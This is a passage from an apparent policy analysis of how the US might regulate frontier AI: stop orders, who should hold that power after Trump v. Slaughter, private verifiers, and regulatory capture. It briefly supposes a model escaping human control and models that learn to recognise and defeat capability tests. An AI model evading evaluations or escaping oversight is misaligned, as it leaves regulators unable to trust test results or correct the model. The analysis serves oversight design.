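Anthropic said on 18 October that it would revise the draft. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that the company planned to reconsider the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model, and stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. The company also faced the opposite complaint from Sacks, who thought a lower bar for counting a model as frontier would cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. On 5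 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early private draft.

As of early December, Anthropic appears not to have published a new text. The "unacceptable risk" test in Amodei's essay of 30 November has no figure for deaths or damage. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that, under the essay's proposals, states could also pass stricter rules. The October draft would have overridden some of those rules. The essay leaves open whether a judge would still have to approve an order to stop a model before it took effect.

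### Wrongly stopping and wrongly waiting

The June suspension shows the harm a mistaken order could do. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Legion told the court that the restrictions were doing its Canadian developers "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Security specialists also lost a tool for finding flaws before criminals did. A researcher quoted in R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* called the order an own goal for national defence, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that it had not improved safety. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so defenders could still use those.

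A mistaken order could do more lasting damage by discouraging people from reporting flaws. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw, as outside testers are supposed to, and within days the model was unavailable. If any serious jailbreak report can lead to a shutdown, developers have reason to discourage testing, and customers that depend on the model have reason not to report what they find.

Waiting too long to stop a model can be much worse than stopping it unnecessarily, because some harm can't be reversed. Thezvi objects to Cimino's comparison with workplace safety law, under which officials ask a court for an urgent order against a dangerous site. Workplace hazards threaten a limited number of people, whereas a frontier model might enable a catastrophe or permanently escape human control. On this view, officials should be able to take the model down first and argue the case afterwards.

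Some invented figures show how the two costs compare. Suppose that taking a model offline costs its users and developer $50 million a day. If officials' fears are justified, each day online carries a 1% chance of a $50 billion attack, an expected loss of $500 million. If p is the probability that the fears are justified, stopping the model is worthwhile when

500p > 50, or p > 10%

Requiring officials to show that their fears were more likely than not justified would therefore be too strict for these figures. If p were 30%, each day of waiting would have an expected cost of $150 million and save only $50 million, so two days spent persuading a judge would cost a net $200 million. This is the best argument against the AEGIS procedure.

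The same figures also support short orders. When p is just above 10%, about nine out of ten such orders will be mistaken. A mistaken order that lasts three days costs $150 million, and one that lasts 45 days costs $2.25 billion. Officials should be able to act on weak evidence for a few days, but they should need better evidence to extend an order, because by then they have had time to test the model. ARI's plan comes closest to this, although its substantial-evidence test might not require much stronger evidence at the end than at the beginning. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary keep a model offline for 45 days on a preliminary determination unless the developer wins a hearing or meets the conditions sooner.

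The calculation assumes that officials estimate p honestly. An administration that wanted to punish a company could always claim that p was above 10%, and even a three-day shutdown would hurt the company if it came in the week of a major launch. Requiring a judge to approve the order first would prevent more of this abuse than having a judge review it afterward. How much weight to give the risk of abuse depends partly on how much Congress trusts the officials who would hold this power.

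These orders would do little about a model whose weights are already public, because the developer cannot recall other people's copies. A stop order can only be effective for such a model before release, when officials know least about how people will misuse it. Delay also does less harm at that stage, because nobody depends on the model yet. Congress could reasonably allow a longer provisional order against publishing weights than against a service the developer can switch off at any time.

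## Who should hold the power

Congress could give the power to set standards and stop models to an executive department, an independent commission, an industry-funded body under public supervision, or private verifiers that the government licenses. How far it can trust the people who use that power depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who pays them.

| Holder | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
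|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive department | Limited by government pay, but has classified information | Hours in an emergency | Little from the president | To voters through the president, and to courts |
| Independent commission | Similar | Slower, because members vote | Much less since June 2026 | Senate confirmation, published votes, courts |
| Industry-funded body | Can pay industry salaries | Quick to draft rules, but a public agency must approve them | Some from politicians, less from industry | To the supervising agency |
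| Licensed verifiers | Specialists who work close to the models | Quick to test, but cannot issue orders | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Loss of licence, lawsuits |

### An executive department

The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all public decisions to the Commerce Department. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Senate would not vote on the appointment. A department head who appoints an officer can normally dismiss that officer, and the president can dismiss the department head.

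This makes responsibility clear. If the Under Secretary blocks a harmless model or ignores a dangerous one, voters know which president to blame. But it also reduces predictability. Suppose a developer starts training in February 2029, a few weeks after a new president takes office. The new Under Secretary would need months to change a regulation, but could decide within days which IVOs to investigate or which violations to report to the Attorney General.

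Policy can change just as fast without an election. In May 2026 President Trump scrapped a planned order on government review of AI models after a last-minute call from David Sacks, then signed a slimmer version in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

Naming an official in a statute also doesn't settle who decides in practice. Commerce formally issued the June order against Anthropic's models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as a contest among people with influence over the president. CAISI, the department's AI centre, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on the decision. Congress could require the department to publish its technical staff's assessment with any order, which would leave the Secretary free to overrule the staff but make the disagreement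 public.

### What CAISI can do now

CAISI is the obvious place to find those experts. The administration renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes its work as voluntary agreements and standards. Its staff is small but well regarded. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

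Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and half of a two-year loan brings its annual funding to about $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. IFP, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027. FedScoop reported that Representative Obernolte proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

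IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing time. Even the $84 million estimate covers only the centre's current tasks, such as evaluating models and advising other agencies. A regulator would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to write rules.

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations in June. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration planned to move three of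 the centre's senior officials to the White House.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The June episode lends them some support, since the centre's findings had little influence when it sat deep inside the Commerce Department. But as long as the findings stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a decision followed them.

### An independent commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

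For ninety years, Congress could also limit political control by creating a commission whose members served fixed, staggered terms. The president could dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty or misconduct. If one of five seats came open each year, a new president would need about three years to appoint a majority. A developer could therefore expect policy to change gradually.

The Supreme Court ended most of this protection on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without claiming any misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that Congress could not restrict such dismissals, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*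 (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it.

The Court counted making binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf as executive power. An AI commission that wrote standards or granted licences would do at least one of these things, so the president could probably remove its members at will.

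The exceptions don't help an AI regulator much. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A new AI agency would have no such history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the decision more narrowly, as a ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

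The Court also left open whether Congress can protect inferior officers from dismissal. These officers work under another official below the president, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be one. Older cases let Congress protect some inferior officers, but the Court had described that exception as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking authority. It would be unlikely to cover an official who writes rules for a whole industry.

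Congress can still use procedure to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose an AI commission has five members and needs four votes to change a standard. If the president dismisses two members who oppose a change, the remaining three can't adopt it until the Senate confirms a replacement who agrees with them, so the existing standards would be fairly safe.

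The same rule would let a president paralyse the commission by dismissing two members and nominating nobody. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members. Under an AI licensing law, a commission without a quorum couldn't approve any model, so the law would have to name someone else to decide. It would also need a separate way to issue emergency orders.

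A commission would still have to vote in public, and its dissenters could explain what the majority had ignored, as Jeff Baran did at the NRC in 2019. But it would no longer be very independent of the White House. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who opened an investigation of several AI companies this autumn, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

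Testing could be more independent than enforcement. Congress could put it in a separate office like the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), such an office can't execute the law, so it could test models and publish the results but not order a developer to do anything.

### A regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it. Its rules bind them because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. A new rule normally goes through these steps:

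1. FINRA drafts the rule and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.
2. The SEC publishes the rule for comment.
3. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with securities law. It has 45 days, which it can extend to as many as 240, and the rule takes effect if it misses the deadline.
4. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rule.

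A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. FINRA membership works much like a licence, because a firm that is expelled generally has to leave the business.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI. Industry would provide most of its funding so that the body could hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale tests. Independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board. The body would choose benchmarks to identify frontier models, and developers would at first share those models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

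Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's proposal with Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block releases from the first day. But Hassabis's final stage is also licensing, and it would leave a lot undecided. He suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter, so a developer that trained a model from February to June would probably face different tests at the end than at the start. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. In the proposal, Hassabis didn't say who would decide when voluntary testing was ready to become compulsory, which may be the most important decision for a developer.

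Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version of the watchdog that would report to the SEC. Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's recommendations. Officials circulated a draft executive order, which then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and, despite his earlier praise, Musk had told Trump they were worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Hindustan Times article reports that Trump did not agree to create it.

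Their worry was reasonable, even if they also had rival businesses to protect. No single brokerage can dominate FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and a board with more public members than industry ones. An AI body might get all its funding from half a dozen companies. An executive order also could have created only a voluntary body, since a president can't require companies to join a private organisation without a statute. A company that disliked the tests could have left and taken a sixth of the budget with it.

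### Private bodies with public power

A statute could make membership compulsory, but the Constitution limits the powers government can give private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law, under which private boards proposed prices and a public agency decided. The Court later upheld a similar arrangement in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, where a private company calculated telecoms contributions but the FCC had the final say.

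Recent cases have tested how much supervision is enough. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because Alpine might go out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA continue its hearing but barred it from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

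There has been a similar legal fight over horse racing. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, struck down the rulemaking powers of a private racing authority because the FTC could not modify the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power a few weeks later. The Fifth Circuit then accepted the authority's rulemaking powers but rejected its enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

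A private AI standards body would therefore be safest if a public agency approved its rules, could rewrite them, and reviewed severe penalties before they took effect. If failing the body's test kept a model off the market, the agency would also need to review failures quickly. But after *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the SEC's members at will. An AI body that reported to the SEC would have some freedom in its daily testing, but the president could still influence which of its rules became binding.

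### Markets for verification

Private bodies could also compete with one another, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets.

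Ball also hopes competition will produce better methods than a single agency could, but would make participation voluntary for developers. Private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between rival laboratories that might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

Choosing targets is the hard part for catastrophic risks. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under a good private regulator and 5% under a bad one. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 95% under the good one and 77% under the bad one, so the government would learn very little from such a period about which kind it had licensed. It would have to inspect the regulators' work, because waiting for results would take too long and risk too much harm.

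The FRONTIER Act gives private firms a smaller role. An IVO could see a developer's unredacted records at any time, but it would not write the rules. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Licensing IVOs protects developers from incompetent assessors, but a developer still has to predict how a private firm will weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

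### When developers pay their auditors

Competition can also reward leniency. In an invented example, a strict verifier finds serious faults in 20% of models and a lenient one in 5%, and each finding costs the developer $100 million in delay. The lenient verifier saves the developer an expected $15 million, so the developer would prefer it even if it charged $10 million more. The strict verifier then has to relax its standards or lose clients, and this race to the bottom can happen without bribery or conscious dishonesty.

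The best evidence on how to stop it comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

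The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than catastrophic risk. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to let developers choose and pay the only people who check them. The summary of the FRONTIER Act describes neither random assignment nor pooled fees. Instead, under the bill, the GAO would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. The Under Secretary might be able to add such safeguards through the licensing rules, but Congress could write them into the bill.

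The threat of losing a licence deters bad work only if someone is likely to notice it. Suppose a verifier can keep a client worth $5 million in profit by overlooking a fault, and its licence is worth $40 million. Overlooking the fault pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 12.5% (5/40). If government examiners repeat one assessment in ten and always spot the fault, the chance is only 10%, but repeating one in five would raise it to 20%, which is enough.

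Officials must also be willing to carry out the threat. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large auditors remained, and prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, in 2005 partly because they feared losing another. A market with two AI verifiers would have the same problem.

### ARI's three phases

ARI would start without relying on private verifiers, because it thinks no healthy market for them exists. Its plan has three phases:

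| Phase | Who examines each developer, for each type of risk |
|---|---|
| One | Government examiners |
| Two | Government examiners and an accredited IVO that the developer chooses |
| Three | An IVO that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

Work would shift to IVOs one type of risk at a time, once the regulator certified that enough accredited firms existed. If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Even in the third phase, the government would repeat some of the work, and only the government would decide whether a developer's framework was good enough.

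Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. No IVO could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners would rotate. These protections are stronger than the FRONTIER Act's, but the plan doesn't require the government to assign IVOs at random. Without that requirement, an official who wanted to hurt a company could pick a hostile examiner.

The revenue cap would be hard to meet in such a small industry. With a cap of 25%, an IVO needs at least four developers as clients. If there were six developers and each hired one IVO for biological risks, only one IVO could meet the cap, assuming equal fees and no other income. If each developer hired two, as in the third phase, three IVOs could meet it. That is enough for some competition, but losing one would weaken it.

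The first phase is the bigger difficulty. Six developers and five types of risk mean 30 sets of examinations per cycle, and CAISI's present funding would pay for about 43 technical staff even if it bought no computing time. Those staff would also have to judge every framework. If Congress adopted this plan without more funding, developers would face long delays or shallow examinations.

### What Boeing's certification shows

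The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades authorised manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, MCAS kept activating until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly, partly because Boeing had not explained the changes clearly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work.

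A 2020 House committee investigation supported that finding. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

Keeping a decision inside government did not always help. FAA staff themselves decided how much training Boeing 737 MAX pilots needed, but they didn't know how MCAS, one of the plane's flight control systems, worked at low speed. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff about MCAS.

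Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. Companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to review certain critical features before it can delegate their approval. In 2019, the agency had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It gave back part of that authority only in September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

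AI verifiers would be separate companies, so their staff would avoid the worst of the pressure that Boeing's employees faced when certifying their own company's planes for the FAA. But the FAA could take work back from Boeing only because it still had people able to do it. A government that delegated all its AI testing could not credibly withdraw the delegation, and might not know when it should.

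### Capture and reliance

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that repeatedly serves an industry at the public's expense because the industry has worked to make it so. This definition is more useful than the broader one that cases like Boeing's lead many people to adopt, which counts any close relationship between a regulator and an industry as capture.

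A regulator can rely heavily on developers without being captured. Suppose a developer reports that a test of models' biological weapons capabilities no longer works because models have learned to recognise it. Officials reproduce the result, ask outside scientists and replace the test. The developer may have wanted the change, but the officials had good grounds for it and could have found out if the developer was wrong. If they instead drop the test because nobody on their staff can run it, they depend on the developer, even if they are honest. They are captured if they drop it because they hope to work for the developer or because the company has complained to their superiors.

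Strict rules can also result from capture, when a leading company shapes them to burden its rivals, so strictness alone doesn't prove that officials are independent.

A regulator under political control can also be captured. A company that can't persuade the experts may persuade the president instead, as several chief executives did over the proposed standards body. A department is most exposed to this, but since *Slaughter* a commission is not much safer. Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary would give senators a say in who holds the office, but not in what the president later tells that person to do.

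Congress can reduce the damage by dividing the work. The Commerce Department is well placed to issue emergency orders because it can act quickly and a court can review the orders within days. Standards don't need that speed, so a commission with a supermajority rule could set them, provided the existing standards stayed in force when it lacked a quorum. Verifiers could do most of the testing if a public fund paid them, the government assigned them by lot, and its own examiners repeated enough of their work. Developers would have to deal with more bodies, but no single appointment would change all their duties at once.

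The law should also require the government to publish its evaluations, with dangerous details removed. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose general procedural rules on agencies, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so *Slaughter* is no obstacle. A president could still dismiss the official who signed an inconvenient report, but the report would already be public.
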